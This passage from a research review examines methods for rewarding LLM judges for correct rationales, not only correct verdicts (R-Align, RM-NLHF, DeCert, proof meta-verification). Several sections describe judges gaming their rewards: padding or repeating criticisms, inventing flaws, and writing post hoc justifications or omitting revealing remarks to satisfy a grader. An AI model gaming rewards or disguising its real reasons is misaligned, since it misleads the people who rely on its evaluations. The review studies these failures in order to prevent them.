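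R-Align gives a correct verdict with flawed reasons the same reward as a wrong verdict. When no rationale in a group passes, all the judgments therefore earn the same reward, and the judge learns nothing from that comparison, even about the verdict. If a judge's rationale passes one time in ten, this happens in 43% of groups of eight. The bonus in RM-NLHF avoids this problem because correct verdicts still earn more than wrong ones.

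On the other hand, all three rewards let a judge learn from groups in which every verdict is correct, whereas a verdict-only reward does not. Such groups are common, so the extra information could be considerable.

Graded scores have a drawback too. If eight judgments have average precisions between 0.30 and 0.34, standardising stretches these small differences to the same scale as the difference between a right and a wrong verdict, even though some of the small differences will be only grading errors.

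### Predicting the bonus where no critique exists

Of the 164,062 comparisons used to train the main RM-NLHF judges, only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 came with human critiques. For the other 78%, Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward. (Lai and colleagues use the same name for their meta-judge, but theirs is a prompted model that always has a reference.)

MetaRM starts as a copy of the judge with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number. Its input is the request, both answers and the judge's critique. On HelpSteer3 it learns to predict the full reward of 0, 1 or 1 + λ, by minimising the squared error. On the other datasets, a program checks the verdict against the label. If the verdict is right, the judge receives

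$$R'=1+\max(0,\;M-1)$$

where M is MetaRM's prediction. If the verdict is wrong, it receives 0.

This formula probably gives too small a bonus on difficult comparisons, because MetaRM isn't given the label. For example, suppose λ is 1 and MetaRM's input implies only an 80% chance that the verdict is right and a 30% chance that the verdict is right and the critique is also good. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, which gives a bonus of 0.1. But if the verdict is right, the chance that the critique is good is 0.3 / 0.8, so the expected bonus should be 0.375. Giving MetaRM the label, which the developers have for every comparison, would remove this error.

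A simpler plan would be to give the bonus where a human critique exists and use the verdict-only reward elsewhere. The researchers tested this by splitting HelpSteer3 at random into two halves and hiding the critiques in one. Using the bonus on one half and the verdict-only reward on the other did worse than using the verdict-only reward on both. They attribute this to conflicting signals. A critique such as "Answer B is clear and comprehensive" gets full reward in one half whenever the verdict is right but loses the bonus in the other, and the judge cannot distinguish the two halves. This could explain why the mixture did worse than giving the bonus everywhere, but not why it did worse than never giving it. The paper does not test the explanation.

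With MetaRM scoring the half without critiques, results improved. The table gives average accuracy over seven test sets for two small models.

| Reward on the half without critiques | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| MetaRM, fixed after initial training | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| MetaRM, updated at every step | 55.5% | 63.6% |

A fixed MetaRM gets worse during training because the judge's critiques drift away from the ones it learned to score. To prevent this, the researchers update MetaRM at each step on the judge's newest HelpSteer3 critiques before it scores the rest. When they compared scores with Gemini 2.5 Pro's at intervals, the fixed version started about as accurate as the updated one and then declined steadily. Updating too aggressively also did harm. With twice the learning rate and two passes per step, the Qwen judge's average fell to 54.1%, lower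 than with the fixed version.

The updated version came close to the judge's results with human critiques on both halves. Since the halves came from the same dataset, this was an easy test of whether MetaRM can replace people. Predicting the value of a critique on, say, safety questions from another source is harder.

The method adds to the training time. One training step took 196 seconds instead of 156 (26% more) for the 7-billion-parameter judge, and 766 seconds instead of 655 (17% more) for the 32-billion-parameter judge. The researchers limited the increase by scoring critiques while the judge was still writing others. Writing and scoring one after the other would have added 85% and 33%, respectively. Developers must also pay for GPT-5-mini, which compares the critiques on HelpSteer3.

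### Better reasons, mostly on familiar material

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, training the judge with average precision raised its rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 0.2505 to 0.3718. This is close to the 0.4 scored by the best models, which are probably far larger. On the creative-writing comparisons, which had different annotators and were not in the training data, the judge's consistency rose only from 0.2385 to 0.2526.

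The verdict-only copy fell to 0.1677 on creative writing, so the reward for reasons made a large difference there, but mainly by preventing a loss. The large gain on HelpSteer3 seems to reflect familiarity with the dataset more than better judgment. The training and test lists came from the same dataset, and the researchers split the comments into separate points the same way, so a judge can raise its score by learning which kinds of fault these annotators usually write about. If the judge had become generally better at finding what decides a comparison, we would expect more of the gain to carry over to creative writing.

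The share of the judge's reasons that cited specific evidence also rose, from 93.6% to 98.7%, whereas under the verdict-only reward it fell to 45.4%. One-sided praise almost disappeared, dropping from 17.76% of reasons to 0.05%. Wang and colleagues see this as a return to evidence and genuine comparison. A simpler explanation is that the reference lists contain mostly faults, so praise earned almost no reward. Although nearly every reason cited evidence, the judge still missed more than 60% of what the annotators had noticed.

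For R-Align, the table shows spurious correctness, the percentage of correct verdicts whose rationale fails the check.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Verdict only | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HelpSteer3 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, RewardBench 2 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, PPE-Preference | 45.2 | 47.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, HelpSteer3 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, RewardBench 2 | 20.1 | 29.0 | 14.6 |
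| Qwen3-14B, PPE-Preference | 36.9 | 45.7 | 26.9 |

R-Align improved on the untrained model in all six comparisons, including the three where verdict-only training had made the 14-billion-parameter model clearly worse. Even with R-Align, more than a quarter of that model's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 and PPE-Preference still failed the check on their reasons.

GPT-OSS-120B graded the judgments during training and Gemini 3 Pro graded them in the test, so the judges can't have improved merely by exploiting quirks of the training grader. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references for both, so a judge that learned to mention the kinds of things Gemini mentions would also do better in the test. The problem is greatest for comparisons that had only a label, because where Gemini justified the label by a trivial difference, R-Align rewards the judge for guessing the same justification. Lai and colleagues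 acknowledge that the method can be no better than the human annotations or the model that writes its references.

The grader may not need to be a good judge. When GPT-OSS-120B judged HelpSteer3 comparisons without a reference, 37.9% of its correct verdicts had failing rationales. When it graded a 14-billion-parameter judge, it had the reference to go by, and that judge ended up with a rate of 29.2%.

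### Effects on the verdicts

Rewarding reasons improved the verdicts in most of the experiments, although having to learn two things at once could have made them worse. The table compares the judges rewarded for average precision with copies rewarded only for correct verdicts.

| Model and benchmark | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
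| Qwen3-30B-A3B, RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The gains on JudgeBench are the most interesting, because its verdicts have an objective standard and its comparisons were not used in training. The smaller model improved most on mathematics, from 78.6% to 91.1%, and then on knowledge questions, from 55.8% to 66.9%. The larger model improved most on code, from 76.2% to 95.2%. The researchers conclude that training on verdicts alone does not teach a judge what makes code correct, while training on reasons does. The code part of JudgeBench is weak evidence for this, because it has only 42 comparisons and the larger model's gain amounts to eight of them. Code accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 3 to 4 points for both models, which is better evidence.

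R-Align changed verdict accuracy much less. The larger judge scored 3.9 points higher on RewardBench 2 than it did with verdict-only training, but accuracy changed by less than one point in the other five comparisons. Reasons can therefore improve by this measure while verdict accuracy stays almost the same.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the bonus in RM-NLHF by removing it and keeping everything else the same. They report that average accuracy over seven benchmarks rises from 61.58% without the bonus to 64.81% with it. The second figure appears to be wrong, because the seven scores listed for the judge trained with the bonus average 63.44%, and no single benchmark shows a gain as large as the reported average of 3.23 points. If the individual scores are right, the bonus adds about 1.9 points on average, and between 0.4 and 3.2 points on each benchmark.

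This correction matters for another of their conclusions. They also trained MetaRM on the datasets without critiques, using rough targets based on the verdict, and the judge averaged 63.3%. Comparing this with the uncorrected 64.8% suggests that critiques from HelpSteer3 alone make better training material, but the corrected figure of 63.4% is only 0.1 points higher, too small a difference to support that conclusion.

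RM-NLHF's 7-billion-parameter judge is nearly 6 points ahead of an RM-R1 judge built on the same starting model. But the control, a copy trained without the bonus, is 4 points ahead of the RM-R1 judge, so about two thirds of the lead comes from other differences, such as the training data.

### Ways to earn the reward without judging better

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues dropped the verdict from the formula and rewarded only the reasons. The judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. It could list three real faults in answer A, then choose A and still earn the full reward. Multiplying by V solves the problem, because the judge then has to choose the labelled answer as well to earn the reward.

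As a related safeguard, RM-NLHF withholds the bonus when the verdict is wrong. Without this safeguard, average accuracy was 62.8%, only 0.6 points below the recalculated average for the full method. The difference was clearer during training, when the two versions progressed alike at first but the critiques from the judge without the safeguard later stopped improving or got worse.

The choice of similarity score also mattered. Recall, the share of human arguments that the judge matches, had been among the most accurate scores in the team's small test on 49 critiques, but it failed as a reward. The judge learned to write many criticisms so that some would match, and its reward rose while its accuracy on the benchmarks fell. A judge that lists ten faults to include the one fatal error has a recall of 1 but an F1 of only 0.18, so the researchers switched to F1.

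The judge also learned to exploit F1 scoring. Late in long training runs, it began to repeat the same criticism over and over. Its outputs became extremely long and its critique scores rose, while the reward for correct verdicts fell. The grader's instructions now begin with a check for repetition, and a critique that fails it scores zero.

These episodes show that a score can be accurate on ordinary critiques and still be a poor reward. The 49 critiques came from judges that had no incentive to exploit the score. Training pushes a judge toward outputs that score well, and these will include some that the grader wrongly scores highly. Average precision has a similar weakness, because extra reasons at the end of the list can raise the score but never lower it. Its designers don't report that the judge exploited this, but a developer who uses the formula should monitor the length of the lists.

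### Invented flaws in mathematical proofs

A similar problem arose in grading proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. This verifier lists any problems it finds and then gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors, or 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. If s is the score that mathematical experts gave the proof and s′ is the verifier's score, the reward is

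$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

provided the output has the right format. The formula ignores the list of problems. For a flawed proof, the verifier could invent a problem that did not exist, give the right score and receive full reward. It could even give every proof 0.5 without reading it and never earn less than half the maximum.

The team responded by adding a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts rated how good a sample of the verifier's analyses were, and the team trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. It checks whether the problems in an analysis really exist and whether they justify the score. The new reward multiplies the two parts:

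$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

If the verifier correctly scores a flawed proof 0 but justifies that score with an invented gap, R<sub>score</sub> is 1. An R<sub>meta</sub> of 0 now makes the total reward 0 instead of 1.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier that measured this quality had also supplied the reward, so its ratings would have risen even if the verifier had learned only how to get high ratings from it. Ratings by the experts before and after training would have been stronger evidence.

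Unlike the meta-judges above, the meta-verifier has no reference to compare with. Working without one is easier for proofs, because anyone can check a claimed gap by looking at that line of the proof. Shao and colleagues observe that checking a stated problem takes less skill than finding one, and they used this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem. A low score becomes the label only if the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses behind it. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof is labelled correct. The remaining cases go to experts or are dropped.

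In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling. The team says the procedure's labels agreed well with expert judgment but gives no figures. An objection to a proof affects the label only once it has been confirmed, so the reasons help determine the label. In preference data, by contrast, the label usually comes before the reasons.

### Reasons written for the grader

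A serious objection to all these rewards is that they may teach a judge to write reasons that its grader scores highly. The judge would still choose by length or layout, then name a specific fault because specific faults earn reward. Its reasons could even be true and support the verdict without having influenced it.

Such a judge could mislead readers more than one trained on verdicts alone. A careful reader who sees only "Answer B is clearer and more comprehensive" suspects that the judge did not check much. But if the judge writes that answer A exceeds the 100-character limit, the reader assumes that it counted the characters and based its verdict on the count. Training on reasons makes that assumption less reliable, because it gives the judge an incentive to mention the limit however it reached its verdict.

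Wang and colleagues' formula multiplies a score for the judge's list of reasons by a score for its verdict, so a judge that settles on B at once and then looks for A's faults can earn full reward. The formula therefore does not require the reasons to "structurally necessitate" the verdict, which is what Wang and colleagues say they want. The same is true of R-Align and RM-NLHF. All three methods reward reasons that agree with a reference, without testing whether the verdict depends on those reasons.

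The best reply is the higher accuracy on JudgeBench. No grader reads the judge's reasons in that test, so a judge can't find more correct answers by pleasing one. Learning to look for the faults that people notice seems to have made these judges better at choosing. R-Align gives less support. On HelpSteer3, its smaller judge had 10 points less spurious correctness than the verdict-only copy but was only 0.2 points more accurate. We would see the same result if the judge had only learned to report its reasons better, or to invent more acceptable ones. In the long RM-NLHF runs where the judge repeated itself, it had clearly begun to write for the grader instead of judging.

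When a judge thinks at length before writing a critique, developers can limit the damage by scoring the critique but not the thinking trace, as RM-NLHF does. Suppose a judge's trace contains the remark "B is longer, so people probably preferred B." A grader that scored the trace would penalise this remark, and the judge could learn to omit it while still favouring longer answers. If no grader scores the trace, the judge gains no reward by omitting the remark, and developers who read the trace may still find it.

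Training still affects the trace, though. GRPO gives every token in a judgment the same advantage, so a high score for the critique also reinforces the trace before it. The trace is rewarded for the critique and verdict it leads to, not for how it reads, so the pressure towards concealment is weaker. But the same network writes both texts, and habits learned in the critique could spread to the trace. The trace is also an incomplete record, since a judge may rely on cues that it never puts into words.

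This policy also allows the critique to differ from the trace. In the example from Guo and colleagues, the judge confidently chose multiplication in its final text, although early in its trace it had rated exponentiation more likely. Rewarding the critique could widen such gaps, because the neatest justification will often score better than an accurate account of a close decision.

Developers could measure this by checking how often the decisive reason in a critique also appears in the trace before the judge settles on a verdict. If that share fell during training while agreement with the references rose, the judge would be adding reasons to satisfy the grader. To settle the question for these judges, a researcher who replaced the critique with an opposing one, as in the earlier tests, would also have to replace the trace, since the judge may already have decided there.

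## Checking reasons for soundness and consistency without a reference

The rewards in the previous section need a reference rationale, and a judge can lose reward for a sound reason that the reference lacks. Several teams have tried to check reasons without a reference. DeCert, the most thorough of their methods, checks whether a rationale's claims are true, cover the issues that matter, and are enough to justify the verdict. Simpler methods check only whether the parts of a judge's output agree, or whether a second model reaches the same verdict.

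### From claims to a score

Sun and colleagues have the judge write in a fixed layout. For each criterion, it makes an observation about each answer, then states which answer wins and why. It ends with a short summary and the verdict. Each criterion's weight depends only on the type of request. For general requests, correctness and following instructions count for 0.30 each, completeness for 0.25 and clarity for 0.15. For code and science, correctness counts for 0.40.

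The first score is soundness. A program splits the rationale into separate claims and records which claims rest on which others. For each claim j, a language model estimates how well the answers support its factual content (g<sub>j</sub>) and how well it follows from the claims it rests on (ℓ<sub>j</sub>). Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The validity of a claim is the lowest product found anywhere in the chain that leads to it:

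$$q_j=\min_{h\in\text{chain}(j)} g_h\,\ell_h$$

Suppose a judge writes that answer A has 119 characters, that A therefore breaks the limit of 100, and that B follows the instructions better. If the count is wrong, the two later claims also lose their validity. Each criterion k gets the validity of its weakest claim, s<sub>k</sub>, and soundness is the product of these values, each raised to the power of its weight ω<sub>k</sub>. If one claim about correctness has a validity of 0.5 and every other claim is fully valid, soundness is 0.5 to the power 0.30, or 0.81. A criterion that the rationale never mentions counts as fully sound, so a judge could get a high soundness score by saying very little.

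The second score, coverage, corrects for that. GPT-4o-mini reads the request and both answers, but none of the judgments, and lists up to six issues that should decide the comparison. It gives each issue t an importance ρ<sub>t</sub> from 1 to 3 and notes which answer it favours. A model then matches issues to claims one to one, with a score m of 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none:

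$$S_{\text{cov}}=\frac{\sum_t \rho_t\,m_t\,q_t}{\sum_t \rho_t}$$

Here q<sub>t</sub> is the validity of the claim matched to issue t. If the issues have importance 3, 2 and 1, and valid claims match the first fully and the second partly, coverage is (3 + 1) / 6, or 0.67.

### How much the verified claims prove

The third score, decision support, measures whether the verdict follows from what the rationale has established. Let d<sub>k</sub> be +1 if answer A is better on criterion k, −1 if B is better, and 0 for a tie. If the rationale establishes one of these, d<sub>k</sub> is fixed. If it establishes nothing about the criterion, d<sub>k</sub> could be anything from −1 to +1. Let v be +1 for a verdict of A and −1 for B. DeCert computes the smallest margin by which the verdict could win, given everything still unknown:

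$$m=\min_{d}\; v\sum_k \omega_k d_k \qquad S_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1+m}{2}$$

Suppose the judge chooses A on a general request but establishes only that A is clearer. In the worst case, B is better on everything else, so the margin is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70 and decision support is (1 − 0.70) / 2 = 0.15. If the judge instead establishes that A is more correct and follows the instructions better, the margin is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 and decision support is 0.60. Decision support above 0.5 means that, under these weights, the verdict holds even if B is better on every remaining criterion.

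| What the rationale establishes for A | Smallest margin | Decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Better clarity | −0.70 | 0.15 |
| Better correctness | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| Better correctness and instruction following | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Better correctness, ties on the rest | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Better on all four | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score equals the total weight of the criteria on which the chosen answer demonstrably wins, plus half the weight of the demonstrated ties. A judge gains nothing by hiding the losing answer's strengths, because the formula scores an omitted criterion as a loss for the chosen answer. But a rationale that names one fatal factual error and stops there gets only 0.30, even if that error is enough to decide which answer is better. The judge's instructions let it omit a criterion on which the answers don't differ, but the formula treats that omission as missing evidence. Judges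 trained on this score therefore have a reason to work through the whole checklist.

The overall quality score of a rationale is the geometric mean of the three scores (the cube root of their product), so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

### Pairs of judgments with the same verdict

Sun and colleagues use these scores to rank their eight sampled judgments of each comparison. Each judgment is ranked by (O + 0.5Q) / 1.5, where O is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and Q is the quality of the rationale. A correct verdict always scores at least 0.67 and a wrong one at most 0.33, so a wrong verdict never ranks above a correct one, however good its rationale.

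When a group contains both right and wrong verdicts, the highest- and lowest-ranked judgments form a training pair. When all eight verdicts are right, the judgments with the best and worst rationales form a pair if their rationale quality differs by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the roughly 8,000 pairs come from these all-correct groups. The researchers drop groups in which every verdict is wrong. They first train the judge to imitate the top-ranked judgments and then apply DPO to the pairs.

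One such pair of judgments concerns how long light takes to travel 7.15 trillion metres. Answer A correctly gives about 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 instead of multiplying and gets about five minutes. Both judgments choose A. The rationale that identifies the conversion error scores 0.98. The other rationale calls B's five minutes factually correct and prefers A for using the standard rounded speed of light, and it scores 0.49. Training on this pair therefore teaches the judge to prefer the first rationale.

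The pairs are fixed before training, so the judge can't search for outputs that fool the scorer, as the judges in the previous section did by padding or repeating their criticisms. It can still learn the mistakes the scorer made in choosing the pairs.

### Better verdicts and somewhat better reasons

As a control, the researchers trained copies on the same source data but chose the examples by verdict alone. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks outside the training data. On JudgeBench, a comparison counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders.

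| Judge and benchmark | Verdict only | DeCert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, RM-Bench | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 48.3% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RM-Bench | 63.3% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | 39.1% | 42.6% |

The gains are consistent but modest. On JudgeBench, each is 12 or 13 of 350 comparisons. The Llama judge's gain there came mainly from knowledge questions, while its scores on reasoning and mathematics fell slightly.

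The gain was larger on HelpSteer3, where the Llama judge's accuracy in both orders rose 14.8 points, from 45.2% to 60.0%. But that gain is measured against the untrained model, so it includes whatever any training on these data would have achieved. The imitation stage alone, which used some of GPT-4o's judgments as examples, accounts for 8.9 of the points.

The reasons also improved on a measure that DeCert never used in training, average precision against the human reasons from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which rose from 0.2059 to 0.2624. Without the same-verdict pairs it rose only to 0.2212, so those pairs account for nearly three quarters of the gain. This improvement is the best evidence that the scores track something people recognise as a good reason, though the final figure is still low. Non sequiturs fell from 21.5% of reasons to 3.3%, which is unsurprising because DeCert directly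 scores whether conclusions follow. Unsupported claims that an answer is more correct fell less, from 35.0% to 25.1%.

### What the ablations removed

In an ablation, which removes or changes one part of a method to measure its contribution, Sun and colleagues report adding the same-verdict pairs to verdict-only training. The Llama judge's accuracy in both orders rose from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. The two JudgeBench figures are identical to those for the verdict-only judge and the complete method, so the comparison may include another difference, because the complete method also uses rationale quality to choose its other training examples. The extra pairs also mean more training. A cleaner control would add the same number of same-verdict pairs with the preferred one in each chosen at random.

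Two other experiments changed the scoring. Lowering the required difference in quality from 0.25 to 0.20 or 0.15 changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Replacing the geometric mean with an ordinary average lowered accuracy on RM-Bench from 52.9% to 43.0%, below the verdict-only judge's score. The size of this drop is hard to explain, because flawed rationales affected the two averages almost equally often in a separate test. Repeat training runs would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

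No experiment trained a judge without soundness, without coverage or without decision support, so we don't know which of them helps. For what the appendix calls an ablation of the rationale scoring, the researchers edited 2,000 finished judgments and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.05, but they didn't train any judges.

| Edit to the judgment | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
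|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key criteria removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

The scores complement each other, as intended, but decision support should have fallen more often. Under the formula, removing a verified criterion that supports the verdict lowers this score by the criterion's weight, which is at least 0.10. Invented evidence should have a similar effect, because it leaves the criterion unproved. In the example about light, the poor rationale got a perfect 1.00 for decision support, although its finding on correctness rested on a false claim. So the score used in practice seems to have counted conclusions that the soundness check had not confirmed.

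The combined score also fell after some harmless edits. Adding true but irrelevant details lowered it in 20.5% of cases, and adding a true advantage of the losing answer lowered it in 16.5%. The second penalty could discourage judges from acknowledging any strengths in the answer they reject.

Coverage in DeCert depends on a list of issues written by GPT-4o-mini. On 500 comparisons annotated by people, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the issues the annotators identified, and only 32% of the issues it listed matched one of theirs. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30% and 42%. DeCert needs no reference rationale, but it uses a small model's list as a partial substitute for one. A judge that notices a real fault missing from the list gets no coverage credit for it.

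### Agreement across orders and with the analysis

Whitehouse and colleagues tried a much simpler check. Judges often change their verdict when someone swaps the two answers, so in one version of the training the judge earned a reward only if it was right both ways:

$$R=\mathbf{1}[v_{AB}=v^\star]\times\mathbf{1}[v_{BA}=v^\star]$$

The subscripts give the order of the answers. Two independent guesses now earn the reward a quarter of the time instead of half, and a judge that always chooses the first answer earns nothing.

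The control also trained on both orders but earned a separate reward for each. The paper reports how often each judge was right in each order and in both, so readers can calculate how often it was wrong in both. PPE Correctness consists of questions with checkable answers.

| Test and outcome | Separate rewards | Reward for both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, right in both orders | 39.1% | 43.9% |
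| PPE Correctness, right in one | 39.4% | 28.8% |
| PPE Correctness, wrong in both | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 42.0% | 45.4% |
| JudgeBench, right in one | 30.5% | 26.1% |
| JudgeBench, wrong in both | 27.5% | 28.5% |

On PPE Correctness, the judge became more consistent, but its average accuracy over the two orders fell from 58.8% to 58.3%. The share of comparisons it got wrong in both orders rose more than the share it got right in both. Consistent errors can also increase without a reward for consistency. After DeCert training, the Qwen judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 81.4% of HelpSteer3 comparisons, up from 67.9%. It was right in both orders on 62.9%, up from 53.6%, so the share it got wrong in both rose from about 14% to nearly 19%.

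A judge can also score each answer alone, which removes the influence of order altogether. Whitehouse and colleagues trained such a judge, and it was right on 53.8% of comparisons in PPE Correctness, better than either version above. It gave equal scores on 9.4% and preferred the wrong answer on the remaining 36.8%, for reasons unrelated to order.

The reward for reaching the same verdict in both orders does not depend on the rationale. A judge that always picks the longer answer earns the full reward, since swapping the answers does not change their lengths. The reward removes only one bad ground for a verdict, the position of the answers.

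Reasons and verdict can also conflict within a single judgment. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Generative Verifiers*, trained judges to compare answers to questions about images. During training, the judges' analysis often concluded that the second answer was better, but the verdict went to the first. The team attributes this to rewarding only the result. They had also set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero, at least initially, which removed one restraint on such drift.

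They added a second model as a referee, which decides whether the analysis and the verdict agree. With each part scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward is

$$R=\text{result}\times(1+0.5\times\text{consistency})+0.5\times\text{format}$$

A correct, consistent and well-formatted judgment gets a reward of 2. Like the bonus in RM-NLHF, the consistency term counts only when the verdict is right. A correct verdict that contradicts its analysis gets 1.5, while a wrong verdict that follows from its analysis gets 0.5. If a judge's analysis favours the second answer but other cues indicate that the label favours the first, the judge still does better to contradict its analysis.

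The finished judge scored 71.9% on VL-RewardBench, which tests judges on questions about images, up from 64.8% before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues state that removing the consistency term made the judge hallucinate and its evaluations unstable, but their results table doesn't include that run, so how much the term contributed to the gain is unknown. The term should catch plain contradictions between the analysis and the verdict, but an entirely false analysis passes as long as the verdict agrees with it.

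### Checks by a second reader

If a judge's criteria are good, another model should be able to use them. Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, made this part of the reward for a judge that also compares answers about images. The judge writes a rubric, assesses the answers against it and gives a verdict. A second model, called the proxy, then receives the question, the image, both answers and the rubric, but not the judge's assessment or verdict. The reward is

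$$R=r_{\text{acc}}+r_{\text{proxy}}+0.5\,r_{\text{format}}$$

The first term is +1 if the judge's verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. The second term scores the proxy's verdict the same way. The proxy stays fixed throughout training, so the two models can't develop a private code.

Adding the proxy term raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 72.2% to 75.2%. It made almost no difference on two other benchmarks, where accuracy rose from 85.3% to 85.6% on one and stayed at 82.9% on the other. The researchers also gave the trained judges' rubrics to three models that had played no part in training. These models were 0.4 to 4.3 points more accurate with rubrics from the judge trained with the proxy term than with rubrics from the one trained without it, so some of the benefit carried over.

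Unlike the reference-based rewards, this one gives credit for a good rubric even when the judge's own verdict is wrong. The team tried seven alternatives that tied the two terms together, including some that gave no such credit, and all did worse than the simple sum. The evidence is weak because only one run of each was reported, but it suggests that withholding credit for good criteria when the verdict is wrong may waste useful information.

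The method's weakness is that the proxy can see the answers. If it can tell which answer is better without help, it will reach the right verdict with any rubric, so even a useless rubric earns full reward. One remedy would be to have the proxy also judge each comparison without the rubric, and reward only the improvement. Another problem is that the judge writes its rubric after reading both answers, so it can still fit the criteria to its choice, and the proxy will then follow them. The method also doesn't check the assessment that comes after the rubric.

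Unexpectedly, a proxy trained only to imitate good assessments worked better than one given further reinforcement learning on correct verdicts, by 75.2% to 73.4% on VL-RewardBench. Qiu and colleagues suggest that verdict-only training had made the second proxy's evaluations less faithful to the rubric. If so, this is indirect evidence of the drift described earlier. But the second proxy may instead have become better at judging without the rubric, in which case its verdicts would be less informative about the rubric.

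The judge itself can also be the second reader. *ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge on ordinary comparisons and a second task, in a ratio of four to one. In the second task, the judge sees a comparison with two analyses of it, only one of which led to the correct verdict, and has to prefer that one. At test time, the judge writes eight analyses and picks as an anchor the one it generated with the most confidence, measured on that analysis's least certain tokens. It then compares each of the other analyses with the anchor and takes a majority vote among those it considers better.

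| Average accuracy over four benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.7% | 75.1% |
| Reinforcement on verdicts only | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| With the second task added | 75.2% | 76.6% |
| With the second task and the vote | 76.4% | 77.3% |

The second task added 1.7 points for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger. The vote added about another point, but it requires fifteen generated texts per comparison instead of one, so a fair test would compare it with a simple vote over fifteen judgments. The abstract reports that the judge was 10.2 points better than leading alternatives at resisting the influence of order.

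Qin and colleagues argue that comparing two analyses reduces the risk of rewarding post hoc justifications, because the judge learns which analysis is more reasonable. However, the two analyses in a training pair always support different answers, so labelling the better analysis amounts to labelling the better answer. The judge can therefore work out which answer is better and choose the analysis that supports it, without assessing the reasoning. DeCert's same-verdict pairs prevent this shortcut, since both analyses support the same answer and only the reasons differ.

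### The limit of consistency as evidence

Suppose a judge prefers longer answers, and the longer of two answers is in fact better. The judge picks it immediately, then looks for faults in the shorter answer and accurately reports a factual error and an ignored instruction. DeCert would give this rationale a high score because the verdict agrees with the analysis, a second model would reach the same verdict, and swapping the answers would not change it. None of this shows that the judge would have chosen the longer answer even if it had been worse.

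Failing one of these checks is more informative than passing it. In an invented example, 60% of a judge's verdicts depend on its reasons and the other 40% are justified afterwards. A consistency check passes 98% of the first kind and 90% of the second. A pass then raises the chance that a verdict depended on its reasons only from 60% to 62%, while a failure lowers it to 23%. Training on the check makes a pass even less informative, because the judge learns to make its after-the-fact justifications consistent too.

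Models may also overvalue coherence when they check reasons. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied scalar models that score solutions to mathematics problems. Deleting the problem changed the scores much less than altering the numbers in it did. The researchers then used one such model to choose the best of 16 solutions. Average accuracy over four test sets was 66.5% when the model was given the problem and 66.1% when it was not, compared with 64.4% with no selection. Most of the gain from selection therefore remained when the model had only the solutions.

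This makes some sense because a written solution usually repeats the key facts of the problem, and a wrong one often contradicts itself. The experiment didn't involve judges' rationales, but it is a warning about any checker that scores how coherent a text is. DeCert's verifier is given the conversation, both answers, and instructions to test claims independently. These should help, but nobody has tested how much the verifier relies on them.

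A stronger version of DeCert would have a program compute the verdict from the judge's winner on each criterion, as some of the rubric methods do. The judge could still pick an overall winner first and choose its findings to match, so testing whether those findings depend on the answers would still require the edits to decisive facts described earlier.

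## Whether a preference verdict has correct reasons at all

A user asks which season of the TV series *Continuum* shows people having their minds wiped for not paying taxes. Two answers name the same episode and correct the user's claim about taxes, but answer 2 adds an investigation into mysterious deaths. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues print the comments of three HelpSteer3 annotators, who all favoured answer 1. One objected that answer 2 had invented the investigation, another objected to an unsupported claim about debt collection, and the third found answer 2 confusing and praised answer 1 for being concise.

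At least one of these reasons is a matter of fact, since the investigation either occurs in the episode or doesn't, and a judge that overlooks it has made a mistake. When the choice is between two poems or two letters of condolence, there may be several sufficient reasons for a preference, or none that people share. It is then unclear which reasons training should reward as correct.

### Agreement on verdicts and on reasons

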